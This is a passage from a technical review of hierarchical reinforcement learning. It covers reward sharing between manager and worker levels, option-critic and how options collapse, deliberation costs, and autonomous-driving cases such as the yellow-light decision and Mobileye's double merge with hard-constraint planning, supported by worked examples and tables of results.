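k is the number of steps per subgoal, and ε limits how far the worker's policy moves in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The worker's action probabilities lie between f and b, and c is the largest probability of any transition. The bound shows that a steadier worker gives the manager a steadier problem, but it is very loose. If k = 10, c = 1 and b is twice f, the second factor exceeds a million. Since d cannot exceed 1, the bound is then informative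 only if ε is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound also doesn't include λ, so the evidence that CHER reduces non-stationarity comes from the measurements.

A 2021 revision of the paper adds that policies trained with CHER transfer better to new tasks.

### How large a share?

Kreidieh and colleagues varied λ in Ant Gather. Small values raised the worker's return without noticeably changing the task return. Moderate values slowed early learning but improved the final results, apparently because the manager had learned what its subgoals would make the worker do. Large values slowed learning further or stopped it, and didn't raise the worker's return much above what the best moderate value achieved.

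Sharing the worker's losses also changes what the manager optimises. For the car behind the truck, a gentle lane change is worth 88.15 and staying in lane is worth 80. Suppose the worker's reward at each step is minus its distance from the target, measured in lane widths, and the car moves across at a constant speed over 50 steps. The worker's discounted return is then about −21 for the lane change and 0 for the subgoal "stay in this lane", because the car is already there. The manager therefore compares 88.15 − 21λ with 80, and learns to stay behind the truck if λ is above about 0.39.

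The worker in this example changes lanes perfectly. Its return is negative only because its reward penalises its distance from the target along the way, so the shared loss penalises distant subgoals as well as unreachable ones. A reward that penalised only missing the target at the end would avoid this, but it would give the worker less to learn from.

The threshold also depends on the units of the worker's reward. If that reward measured distance in metres, with lanes 3.5 metres wide, λ would have to stay below about 0.11 to produce the same behaviour. The value of 0.02 that worked on the highway therefore may not work on another task, and each new worker reward requires a new search for λ.

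In the 2020 version λ is fixed throughout training, and Kreidieh and colleagues name adjusting it during training as future work. One way to do this is to replace the fixed weight with a constraint: maximise η_m subject to η_w ≥ δ, where δ is the lowest worker return the designer will accept. The program raises λ while the worker's return is below δ and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while the return is above δ. With δ = −25, the lane change is acceptable, so λ falls to zero and the manager chooses the lane change on the task reward alone. With δ = −10, the constraint rules out the lane change. The designer still has to pick a number, but its meaning is now clear because it is in the units of the worker's reward. The constraint applies to the worker's average return, so single attempts can fall far below δ, unlike under a hard constraint enforced outside the reward.

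### Sending the manager's values down to the worker

CHER passes information about the worker up to the manager. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also sends information down to the worker. Its method, GCMR, trains networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. During training, GCMR predicts where the worker's next action would lead and uses the manager's critic to estimate how valuable that state is for the whole task. It then adds this value, with a small weight, to the worker's objective.

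GCMR's aim resembles that of Murphy's proposal to credit a lower level at the end of its goal, but GCMR applies the manager's values to single steps along the way. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the weight between 0.00005 and 0.0005, because a larger one may limit the worker's exploration.

GCMR has two further parts. One limits how sharply the worker's value estimates can change with its action, so that an unfamiliar subgoal is less likely to produce an erratic response. The other extends HIRO's relabelling, which is based on what the current worker would do in the recorded states, even though that worker might never have reached them. GCMR instead uses its learned model to predict the states the worker would have passed through.

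Wang and colleagues added GCMR to an existing method that picks subgoals using landmarks, and tested the combination on simulated mazes and robot arms. Averaged over five runs, it learned faster than the competing methods on eight of ten tasks where only reaching the goal earned a reward, and came second on the other two. Removing either the limit on value estimates or the guidance from the manager's critic lowered final performance. The new relabelling had little effect, probably because small prediction errors add up over many steps.

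In a comparison on one ant maze, HIRO's relabelling worked better than HAC's, but *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* reports that HAC clearly beat HIRO on all three of its tasks. Those tasks reward only reaching a goal, which suits HAC because it learns from extra examples of success that HIRO doesn't have. The maze comparison tested only the relabelling, in a system that already used landmarks to guide exploration. Neither result shows which method would suit a car whose reward depends on speed and comfort throughout the trip.

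GCMR would also need a model of traffic. The robots' states have 7 or 30 dimensions, and Wang and colleagues warn that their simple networks may not work well with the large sets of laser measurements that self-driving cars collect.

### Retraining a planner and a controller on their joint successes

Levels trained separately can also be poorly matched. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies this mismatch in simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The upper level is a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step to generate a series of images showing how the scene should look as the task proceeds. The lower level produces the movements that lead from one image to the next. Both first learn by imitating demonstrations, so neither has a reward of its own. The upper level may then generate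 scenes that a human operator could bring about but the lower level can't.

The ORCHID method runs the two levels together, keeps the first successful attempt at each task, and retrains both levels on those attempts. The planner learns from scenes the controller actually reached, and the controller learns from attempts that followed the planner's own pictures.

On CALVIN, a benchmark that sets a robot five tasks in a row, the original system completed 2.69 tasks on average before failing. After three rounds of ORCHID, it completed 4.28, and after a fourth, longer round, it completed 4.52. FLOWER, a flat model with 950 million parameters and far more training data, completed 4.35.

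ORCHID's training set grows with each round, so these gains could come from extra data instead of a better fit between the levels. To separate the two, Grislain and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with an equal number of successful attempts, for one level at a time and then for both. They also measured how far the scenes that the controller reached were from those that the planner had asked for:

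| Planner learned from | Controller learned from | Tasks completed in a row | All five completed | Distance from planned scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 | 29.0% | 12.30 |
| Successful attempts | Demonstrations | 2.45 | 24.4% | 11.42 |
| Demonstrations | Successful attempts | 2.86 | 33.4% | 12.76 |
| Successful attempts | Successful attempts | 2.89 | 34.7% | 12.56 |

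Retraining only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach but the robot less successful. Grislain and colleagues explain that a subgoal picture doesn't fully determine a movement. The arm can match the picture while holding an object at an angle that spoils the next step, and the old controller had learned its movements from human-made plans. CHER could have the same problem, because its manager shares the worker's losses and so learns to set subgoals that the worker can reach. However, CHER's manager keeps the task reward in its objective and its worker keeps learning, whereas the controller in this test was fixed.

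Retraining only the controller produced most of the benefit, and retraining the planner as well added only 0.03 tasks. The retrained controller had become better at following this particular planner, but not better in general. It succeeded 87.6% of the time with subgoals taken from expert demonstrations, compared with 90.0% for the old one. With the amount of data held equal, the total gain was 0.20 tasks, so most of the rise from 2.69 to 4.28 must depend on the larger training set and the repeated rounds.

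In a block-stacking environment with only ten demonstrations per task, ten rounds of ORCHID raised success from 15.6% to 72.6%, but training stalls if the first system almost never succeeds. ORCHID also judges an attempt only by whether it succeeded. In driving, such a filter would keep a swerve into the left lane as readily as a gentle lane change, and both levels would learn to swerve.

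## Training both levels on the same reward

CHER's upper level learns from the task reward and a share of the lower level's reward. A designer can also drop the subtask reward and train the whole hierarchy on the task reward. This removes the conflict between rewards, but the two levels may also stop doing different jobs.

### Option-critic

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to learn the options' policies and termination conditions from the task reward while the upper level learns to choose among the options. The designer specifies only the number of options. Every option can start in any state.

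The method adjusts each policy in small steps, in the direction that raises the expected return. Let Q(s, o, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s while option o is running:

Q(s, o, a) = E[ r + γU(s′, o) ]

U is the value of arriving in s′, as in intra-option learning. The gradient for the parameters θ of the options' policies is

Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∇θ π(a | s, o) Q(s, o, a)

where π(a | s, o) is the probability that option o takes action a, and μ(s, o) measures how often the car is in state s with option o running, with later visits counting for less. The first sum runs over states and options, the second over actions. An action therefore becomes more likely if it leads to a higher return on the whole task than the alternatives do.

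Q(s, o, a) includes the reward received after the option ends. In the overtake before the motorway exit, it would therefore account for the 6 seconds needed to return from the left lane. The option would learn to finish in the right lane without a pseudo-reward, provided its state includes the distance to the exit. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, in which an option maximises its own reward regardless of its effect on the overall objective.

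The gradient for the parameters ϑ of the termination conditions is

−Σ μ(s′, o) ∇ϑ β(s′) A(s′, o), with A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of letting the upper level choose again, and μ now counts arrivals in s′ with option o running. If continuing is worth less than choosing again, A is negative and training makes the option more likely to stop, which is a learned version of the interruption rule. When the fast car appears partway through the lane change, steering back is worth 12.66 more than finishing. If the upper level would steer back, A is −12.66, and the option learns to stop there.

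Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid, moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, it learned the original task about as quickly as two flat learners and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. With eight options, it also beat the original deep Q-network in three of four Atari games.

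### How options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that their options got shorter during training. They had expected this, because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process and the task reward gives no credit for longer options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, attribute the shortening to the termination gradient. If V(s′) is the value of the best option, A is zero for that option and negative for all the others, so training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. In the Atari experiments in *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), the termination probability quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step and the hierarchy became a flat policy with an extra choice at each step.

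*Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) describes two other forms of collapse. Several options become near copies of one another, or one option takes over the whole task. The second happens because the termination rule quickly suppresses whichever option looks worse, so the favoured option gets all the practice and improves further. In simulated robot control tasks with two options, option-critic ended up relying on only one.

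Their remedy mixes the task reward with a bonus for options that act differently from each other, and makes options stop where their behaviour differs most. Both options stayed in use, and the method outperformed option-critic, although it learned more slowly at first. However, the bonus changes the reward, so where only one steering angle is safe, it still rewards an option for choosing a different one. *The Termination Critic* (2019) keeps training the options' policies on the task reward, but trains the stopping rule for predictability instead of return. This was enough to prevent the options from collapsing onto the same policy.

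Liu and Jing also tested whether longer options contribute anything to option-critic's results. They compared learned termination with a version that forces every option to end after one step, in a four-room grid with a reward of −1 per move. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000:

| Number of options | Learned termination | Always one step |
|---|---|---|
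| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

More options helped a great deal, but letting options last longer than a step made no clear difference. With a reward only at the goal, learned termination shortened training episodes when there were two options, but lengthened them by 11% to 37% when there were eight.

The extra options were compensating for poor exploration. Each option's policy settled on the first action that looked good, which in one version of the grid was the wrong action in about 59% of states. The chance that all eight options were wrong in the same state was 4%. When Liu and Jing added random actions inside the option during training, a single option needed 36.5 steps, far fewer than eight options needed without the random actions. A hierarchy can therefore outperform a flat policy just because it makes up for poor exploration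 settings.

### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost, a penalty η applied each time an option ends, because choosing a new option takes computation. The objective becomes the task return minus the discounted penalties. If an option lasts d steps on average, the penalty is η/d per step, so longer options are penalized less. In the termination gradient, the advantage A becomes A + η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which another option must beat the current one to replace it.

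The charge did lengthen options. In *Amidar*, a game played on a grid of paths, options then lasted from one important intersection to another. Scores also improved, at least for some values of η. These are the results when the termination rule counts only the charge for the current switch:

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
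| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Counting future charges as well gave erratic results. In *Hero*, the score was 0 with a charge of 0.005 and 19,745 with a charge of 0.03. Harb and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

With the charge, both levels still share an objective, but it is no longer the task reward. When the fast car appears, dropping the lane change gains 12.66, so if η is higher than that, the option learns to carry on and cut in front of the fast car. A lower charge still blocks every switch that would gain less than η. The right size for the charge also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplied all the task rewards by ten, the same charge would have a tenth of the effect.

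*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) makes the charge for stopping an option depend on the situation. The charge equals the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. Two seconds into an unobstructed lane change, finishing is worth 7.34 more than steering back, so that is the charge for stopping. When the fast car appears, the charge for steering back falls to zero. Any charge lowers the return, so a program that learned the charge by maximising the return would always set it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues instead train the charge to match the gap in value.

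They compared several charges in the four-room grid, averaging ten runs:

| Charge for ending an option | Steps to the goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Lower the longer the option has lasted | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Gap in value | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The penalty that produced the longest options also produced the longest routes. In a game where the player steers a ball through a maze, the value-gap method reached the goal in 52% of the first ten episodes after the goal moved, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty. Both figures varied widely between runs. The method also depends on accurate values. Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether it converges, since the penalty and the values affect each other during training.

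### Stop or pass at a yellow light

In *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors*, Chen, Wang and Tomizuka (2018) trained a simulated car to respond to a traffic light that stays yellow for three seconds. The car starts 5 to 60 metres from the line at 8 to 12 metres per second. An upper level chooses between stopping and passing, and each choice has its own lower-level policy that sets the acceleration.

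This task is hard for a flat policy because a compromise between crossing and stopping is worse than either. Suppose the car is 28 metres from the line at 10 m/s when the light turns yellow. It can hold its speed and cross in time, or brake at 1.8 m/s² and stop at the line. If it brakes half as hard, it is 2 metres short of the line when the light turns red, travelling at 7.3 m/s, too fast to stop before the line. Neural networks tend to respond smoothly to small changes in their input, so they have difficulty learning to switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other.

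The levels share only part of their reward. Every policy incurs penalties for departing from 10 metres per second, for accelerating or braking, and for rolling backwards. The final penalty, which has by far the largest weight, differs:

- The passing policy is penalised for the distance still to go when its time runs out.
- The stopping policy is penalised for crossing the line or stopping too far before it.
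- The upper level is penalised if the car has not crossed when the light turns red, by its speed divided by the remaining distance.

The printed formulas measure distance with opposite signs at the two levels, but this reading is the one that fits the tasks.

These penalties can conflict because getting closer to the line reduces the lower level's penalty but increases the upper level's. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second when the passing policy fails. If it is 10 metres short, the lower level's penalty is 10 and the upper level's is 1, before weighting. If it is half a metre short, the lower level's penalty is 0.5 and the upper level's is 20. The conflict occurs only when the upper level chooses to pass and the car can't cross in time.

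Chen and colleagues trained the lower-level policies first, for 2,000 rounds, and then the upper level for 150. Their baseline, a flat policy trained for 5,000 rounds on the upper level's reward, ended with a clearly lower average return than the hierarchy. In a test from 500 random starts, the hierarchy's accelerations formed two groups, one for stopping and one for passing. The flat policy's accelerations formed a single group because it always tried to pass, and it often crossed after the light had turned red. Chen and colleagues present these results in plots and don't give success rates.

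The hierarchy differed from the flat policy in its structure, its extra subtask penalties and its staged training. With no ablation of the rewards, the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. It would have helped to train the stopping and passing policies on the upper level's reward too.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Behaviors in Autonomous Driving*, come closer to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. In a racing simulator, one network chooses between changing left, changing right and following the lane, and also outputs the steering and acceleration for each choice. A single reward trains the whole network. Compared with a flat version of the same learning algorithm, the hierarchical version raised the average speed by about 2 metres per second, added about three lane changes and raised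 the success rate by 3 percentage points. With 100 test episodes, the gain in success rate could be due to chance. The network also chooses again at every step, so the test does not cover longer options, and no version trained the two levels on separate rewards.

### Motion guidance at two timescales

The highway system of Jin and colleagues has two levels that learn from the same stream of rewards and are trained as two linked decision processes. Each step of the upper process lasts about a second, and its action is a lane (left, current or right) and a distance to a target point in that lane. Each step of the lower process lasts a tenth of a second, and its action is a steering angle and an acceleration.

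The two levels are linked by the motion guidance, a series of points on a smooth curve from the car to the target. These points are part of the lower level's state, and the program recalculates them relative to the car at every short step. As a result, "change left" becomes "keep lane" once the car has crossed the lane marking, without a new decision from the upper level.

The lower level's reward combines a penalty of 10 for a violation, a penalty for risk, a term for speed, and penalties for large or sudden changes in steering and acceleration. As printed, the speed term increases as the car gets further from its target speed, which contradicts the stated aim and is presumably a misprint. When one guidance ends, the lower level's update includes the value under the next guidance. This avoids the problem in MAXQ, where a subtask's value leaves out what happens after the subtask ends.

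Sharing the reward has drawbacks here too. The risk penalty includes the risk of the upper level's guidance, so the lower level is penalized for a choice it didn't make. The two objectives also differ slightly, because the upper level learns from average rewards. Guidance that a safety rule cuts off after two steps counts as much as guidance that lasts for ten.

The safety mechanism estimates risk from how close the guidance comes to other vehicles. If the upper level's choice exceeds a risk threshold, the program replaces it with the highest-valued alternative below the threshold, or with the least risky one if none qualifies. If the risk becomes too high while the car is moving, the program takes the action with the highest estimated value in the range between the lower level's action and that of a cautious rule-based controller. Both levels then learn from the corrected actions. The mechanism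 is weaker than a hard constraint, because the lower level's original action may still have the highest estimated value.

Jin and colleagues trained every method for 2,000 episodes with five random seeds and tested it on 100 episodes of dense simulated traffic:

| Method | Total reward | Speed (m/s) | Average acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Collision rate as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 68.2 | 8.9 | 0.98 | 0.01% |
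| Learned upper level, rule-based control | 72.7 | 10.4 | 0.42 | 0.33% |
| Two learned levels, one timescale | 73.2 | 10.0 | 0.59 | 0.29% |
| Implicit hierarchy, one timescale | 81.4 | 11.2 | 0.54 | 0.10% |
| Two timescales, choice of manoeuvre only | 78.9 | 11.0 | 0.49 | 0.09% |
| Two timescales, continuous target only | 79.3 | 11.2 | 0.50 | 0.11% |
| Their method without the safety mechanism | 85.0 | 12.7 | 0.31 | 0.07% |
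| Their full method | 89.1 | 12.6 | 0.33 | 0.03% |

The full method earned 9.5% more reward than the best alternative, and drove faster and more smoothly. The flat policy had the fewest collisions, but mainly because it followed slower traffic. A collision rate of 0.01% is impossible if it means the share of 100 episodes that ended in a collision, since a single collision would be 1%. The figures would make sense if they were fractions and the percent sign was a mistake. The full method would then have crashed 3 times and the version without the safety mechanism 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

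On recorded motorway traffic, the full method scored 96.8 and the best alternative scored 95.6. That gap is small compared with the spreads of 5.5 and 7.0 that Jin and colleagues report for the two scores.

The only ablation removes the safety mechanism, and no version gives the lower level a separate reward for following the guidance. The other hierarchies differ in their learning algorithms and action types as well as their timescales. The experiments therefore don't show whether the shared reward caused the gains.

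### Escaping slow traffic

In *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2025), the car starts in the far-left lane behind a slow vehicle, with another blocking the lane to its right. To get past, it has to slow down, change lanes behind the second vehicle and then accelerate. The reward depends mostly on speed, so the car loses reward before it gains any.

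Suppose the slow vehicles drive at 10 metres per second. Ignoring the small terms for steering and lane position, following them earns 0.13 per step, slowing to 7.5 earns 0.07, and driving at the ideal 15 earns 1. With the study's discount factor of 0.8, following forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.67. Escaping gives 0.83 if the car spends ten steps at 7.5, but only 0.65 if it spends twelve. Escaping can be the better choice, but the learner can learn this only by completing the whole manoeuvre through trial and error.

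The flat agent never learned to escape. Instead, it followed the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, and more random exploration early in training didn't help. It trained for only 2,000 episodes, far fewer than are used in large-scale training of flat driving policies.

Zhang and colleagues trained the hierarchy in two stages. First, the upper level learned to set a target lane and speed while a rule-based planner carried them out. The upper level could set a new target only when the car was within 0.3 metres of the lane centre and 0.3 metres per second of the target speed. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers kept the best upper level and trained a lower level to replace the planner. This lower level learned from the same task reward as the upper level and, unlike the controller in h-DQN, received no reward for reaching the targets.

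| Measure | Flat agent | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped, last 50 training episodes | 0% | 60% |
| Escaped, 300 tests | 0% | 97.67% |
| Average speed in tests (m/s) | 10.29 | 13.42 |
| Accidents in tests | 0% | 2.33% |

The tests used an easier trap with the same starting distances each time, which may explain why the escape rate was much higher than in training. The 2.33% corresponds to seven accidents, so the hierarchy was faster but somewhat less safe. The upper level also set a new target at every step during tests, although it had committed to each target during training.

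The flat agent and the hierarchy had the same task reward, so the shared reward alone can't explain the escapes. The hierarchy also had a ready-made planner while its upper level was exploring, which the flat agent did not. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the upper level discounts once per target or once per step. If it discounts once per target, the later reward would also have counted for more. Their training curves show the hierarchy doing better than h-DQN, but h-DQN has no planner stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. A clean test would keep the two-stage training and change only whether the lower level learns from the task reward or from reaching its targets.

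## The double merge: learned decisions above a planner with hard constraints

In most of the systems above, a collision is one penalty among several in the reward, so gains elsewhere can make up for it. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye took safety out of the reward. Their upper level learns what the car should try to do. A lower-level planner, which does not learn, then chooses the path within limits that no reward can outweigh.

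### Two streams of cars that have to cross

The test case is the double merge, in which cars enter a shared stretch of road from both the left and the right. Some should stay on their own side, while others must cross before the stretch ends. A car that fails to cross in time leaves on the wrong road.

The merge area is 100 metres long. The car receives its target side 300 metres before the area, and it observes the position, speed and heading of every vehicle within 100 metres. At 16 metres per second, it covers the full 400 metres in 25 seconds and makes 250 decisions, ten per second. The reward covers success, the smoothness of the car's path and the comfort of the other vehicles, so forcing a way through is not enough.

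The other drivers also cause a theoretical problem. The theorem about fixed options assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. But a driver who has just let two cars in may be less willing to admit a third, and a list of positions and speeds doesn't record that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use a policy gradient method, which needs no such assumption. The program drives a whole trajectory, adds up its return R, and changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

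R Σ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps. Choices on a trajectory with a high return become more likely. On average this gives the true gradient however the other drivers behave, because the probabilities of their responses don't depend on θ. But individual estimates are noisy, since a single return has to credit or blame 250 choices.

### Why a bigger crash penalty doesn't work

Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed merge, −1 for a missed one and −r for an accident. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by about pr. With r = 1,000, a policy that crashes once in a million merges loses 0.001, and completing one extra merge in 2,000 makes up for that. To keep the accident probability as low as p, the designer must therefore set r far above 1/p.

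Such a large penalty makes the return vary enormously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is close to pr² when p is small and r is at least 1/p. The table sets r to ten times 1/p:

| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Variance, about pr² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 316 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 316,000 |

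The last row uses the accident probability they give as an example of a suitable goal. All returns without an accident lie between −1 and 1, but the standard deviation across all returns is 316,000. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 10¹³ trajectories, or nearly 8 million years of driving at 25 seconds each. An accident would happen about once every 790 years on average. Subtracting a baseline from each return, a common way to reduce noise, doesn't help, because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents.

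These figures assume that accidents are as rare in training as on the road. A simulator can stage dangerous scenes more often and give each accident less weight. If one simulated trajectory in 1,000 ends in an accident, and each accident counts for a millionth of its penalty, the average penalty stays the same but the variance falls from 10¹¹ to 10⁵. To set that weight, the designer would need to know how much rarer such scenes are in reality, and a variance of 10⁵ is still very high. The argument is therefore strongest against learning safety from ordinary driving.

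Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a similar problem affects testing. Their goal is at most one fatality per 10⁹ hours of driving. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of completing 10⁸ test hours without a fatality, and every change to the software would require a new test.

### Desires and the planner

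The 2016 design divides the policy into two functions. The learned upper level maps the state to a set of "Desires", and the planner maps the Desires to a trajectory. The Desires consist of:

- a target speed
- a target lateral position from 1 to 4 in steps of a half, where 2 is the centre of lane 2 and 2.5 is the marking between lanes 2 and 3
- a label for every other vehicle: "give way", "take way" (go first) or "offset" (keep a distance from it)

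A trajectory is a list of ten positions, 0.1 seconds apart, so each plan covers one second. The planner gives every trajectory a cost, which is a weighted sum of several parts. The speed cost adds up the squared differences from the target speed, and the position cost adds up the distances from the target position. For a vehicle whose predicted path crosses the car's own, let t be the time at which the car reaches the crossing point and t′ the time at which the other vehicle does. The costs are then

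give way: max(0, t′ − t + 0.5)

take way: max(0, t − t′ + 0.5)

so either cost is zero if the right vehicle arrives at least half a second before the other. For "offset", the cost depends on the distance between the two paths. The designer can add a further cost for rough driving.

The planner then chooses the trajectory that minimizes its objective while satisfying the hard constraints. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two examples of these constraints: the car must stay on the roadway, and it must keep away from where another vehicle is likely to be at nearly the same moment. Other designs put constraints inside the options, or inside the Q-learning of a flat policy.

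A plan that is safe for one second can still lead to a crash afterwards. It could end with the car 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle and travelling at 16 m/s. Even braking at 10 m/s², the car would need 12.8 metres to stop.

The 2017 paper addresses this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping safe distances and responding when a distance becomes unsafe. A car must be able to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. For two cars travelling at 16 metres per second with equally good brakes, the gap must be at least 8 metres if the rear car takes half a second to respond and doesn't speed up in that time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every car follows the rules, but a collision may still be unavoidable if another driver breaks them.

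The constraints also have to work nearly every time. In the worst case simulated in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a driving policy and safety monitor with a combined failure rate of 10⁻⁵ had a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours. Adding a monitor therefore isn't enough if the two together still fail that often.

### One path through the option graph

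With three other vehicles nearby, there are 7 × 27 = 189 combinations of position and labels for each target speed. With ten vehicles, there are more than 400,000. The *option graph* replaces this one large choice with a series of small ones. Each decision starts at the root, and a learned policy at each node chooses which arrow to follow next, until the route reaches an end point. The route determines the Desires.

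For example, a car in lane 2 at 16 metres per second has to reach lane 3, but the gap there is too short. Its route might be:

| Decision | Possible choices | Choice | Resulting Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Prepare, merge | Merge | |
| Lane | Change left, change right, stay | Change towards lane 3 | |
| How to change | Go, push, stay | Push | Lateral position 2.5 |
| Speed | Same, accelerate, decelerate | Decelerate | Target speed 14 m/s |
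| Car A | Give way, take way, offset | Give way | Let A pass |
| Car B | Give way, take way, offset | Take way | Go ahead of B |
| Truck C | Give way, take way, offset | Offset | Keep clear of C |

"Push" moves the car onto the lane marking to signal that it is trying to enter the lane. "Go" would have set the position to 3, and "stay" would have left it at 2. The size of the speed reduction is an assumption, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't specify it. The nodes that label vehicles share one set of parameters, so the same network can handle any number of vehicles.

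The graph makes each decision easier to inspect, because an engineer can see whether the car failed to merge after choosing "stay" or after giving way to too many vehicles. Most of its levels are options only in a loose sense, though, because they are parts of a single decision.

### From 250 steps to 20 or 30

The variance of the policy gradient estimate grows with the number of steps in an episode. The graph shortens episodes in two ways. First, the higher nodes can choose once a second, or whenever a termination condition ends the previous choice, which reduces 250 decisions to about 25. Second, the lower nodes can learn from their own short episodes. Once the higher nodes have chosen "change lane" and "go", for example, the labelling nodes can learn from the next two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps. If every step adds a similar amount of independent noise, a tenfold reduction in steps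 reduces the variance about tenfold.

The short episodes need their own reward, however, which introduces a subtask reward inside the learned part of the system. Suppose giving way to another car avoids a discomfort penalty of 0.05 in the next three seconds but raises the chance of missing the merge by ten percentage points. A missed merge earns 2 less than a completed one, so giving way lowers the expected task return by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A policy trained only on the reward from those three seconds would still learn to give way, which is the same conflict as in the overtake before the motorway exit. A suitable pseudo-reward could prevent this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't specify the reward for these episodes.

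### What the planner will allow

The planner has no subtask reward to learn from, but it does minimise a cost, and that cost differs from the task reward.

The planner's behaviour depends heavily on the weights in its cost. Staying 1 metre per second off the target speed throughout a plan adds 9 to the cost before weighting, because the plan contains nine speed measurements. Reaching a crossing point at the same moment as a vehicle labelled "give way" adds only 0.5. With equal weights, the planner would hold its speed and largely ignore the label until a hard constraint forced it to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't report their weights. The task reward also includes other vehicles' comfort, which affects the planner's cost only through the labels.

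The upper level can partly compensate, because it learns from how the car drove. If "give way" has little effect alone, the upper level can learn to request a lower speed as well. But it can't obtain a trajectory that the planner wouldn't choose under any combination of Desires. If an engineer changes the planner's weights after training, the same Desires will produce different driving, so the upper level may need retraining.

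Sometimes the constraints make a request impossible. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 metres per second and will reach a crossing point in 0.8 seconds, while another vehicle will reach it in 0.6. The upper level chooses "take way". To arrive half a second ahead, the car would have to get there in 0.1 seconds, which it can't do. If the constraints require at least 0.3 seconds between the two arrivals, it can't hold its speed either. It could brake quite hard, at about 4 m/s², and arrive at 0.9 seconds, but it would then be giving way.

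The planner can do little to change which vehicle arrives first. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for a second gains 1.5 metres, or less than a tenth of a second at this speed. The upper level therefore has to create the gap several seconds earlier by choosing the right speed, and learn which "take way" requests will succeed. The planner's rule stays fixed, but the result also depends on the planner's predictions of where other vehicles will go, and the upper level may not observe those predictions.

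The constraints also hide some consequences of bad requests from the upper level. If the planner prevents a crash, the upper level loses reward only for the rough braking or the missed merge. If these penalties are small, it could keep making dangerous requests and rely on the planner to prevent crashes. Safety would then depend entirely on the constraints and predictions. Foretellix's *Misc stuff* (2017), a blog post from a company that makes testing tools for self-driving cars, notes that the planner may fail to satisfy a desire and expresses doubt that the design solves every safety problem.

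RSS makes it clearer when a car may go first. A car without priority may merge if the car with priority has room to stop. A car with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarise this as "right of way is given, not taken". An upper level trained with these rules could learn to request "take way" only when the other car has room to respond.

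### Imitation, then self-play

Training began with imitation of human drivers. Recordings show a driver's trajectory but not which path through the option graph would have produced it. The program inferred the vehicle labels from what happened next. If the driver went ahead of another car, it labeled that car "take way". For some other nodes, it adjusted the policies to make the driver's whole trajectory more likely. Human drivers don't follow the planner's constraints, so the upper level may have learned some instructions at this stage that the planner could not carry out.

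The second stage used policy gradients in a simulator, where the cars learned from one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided the cars into two sets and kept one set's policy fixed while the other learned. When learning converged, the sets swapped roles, and this continued for 10 rounds.

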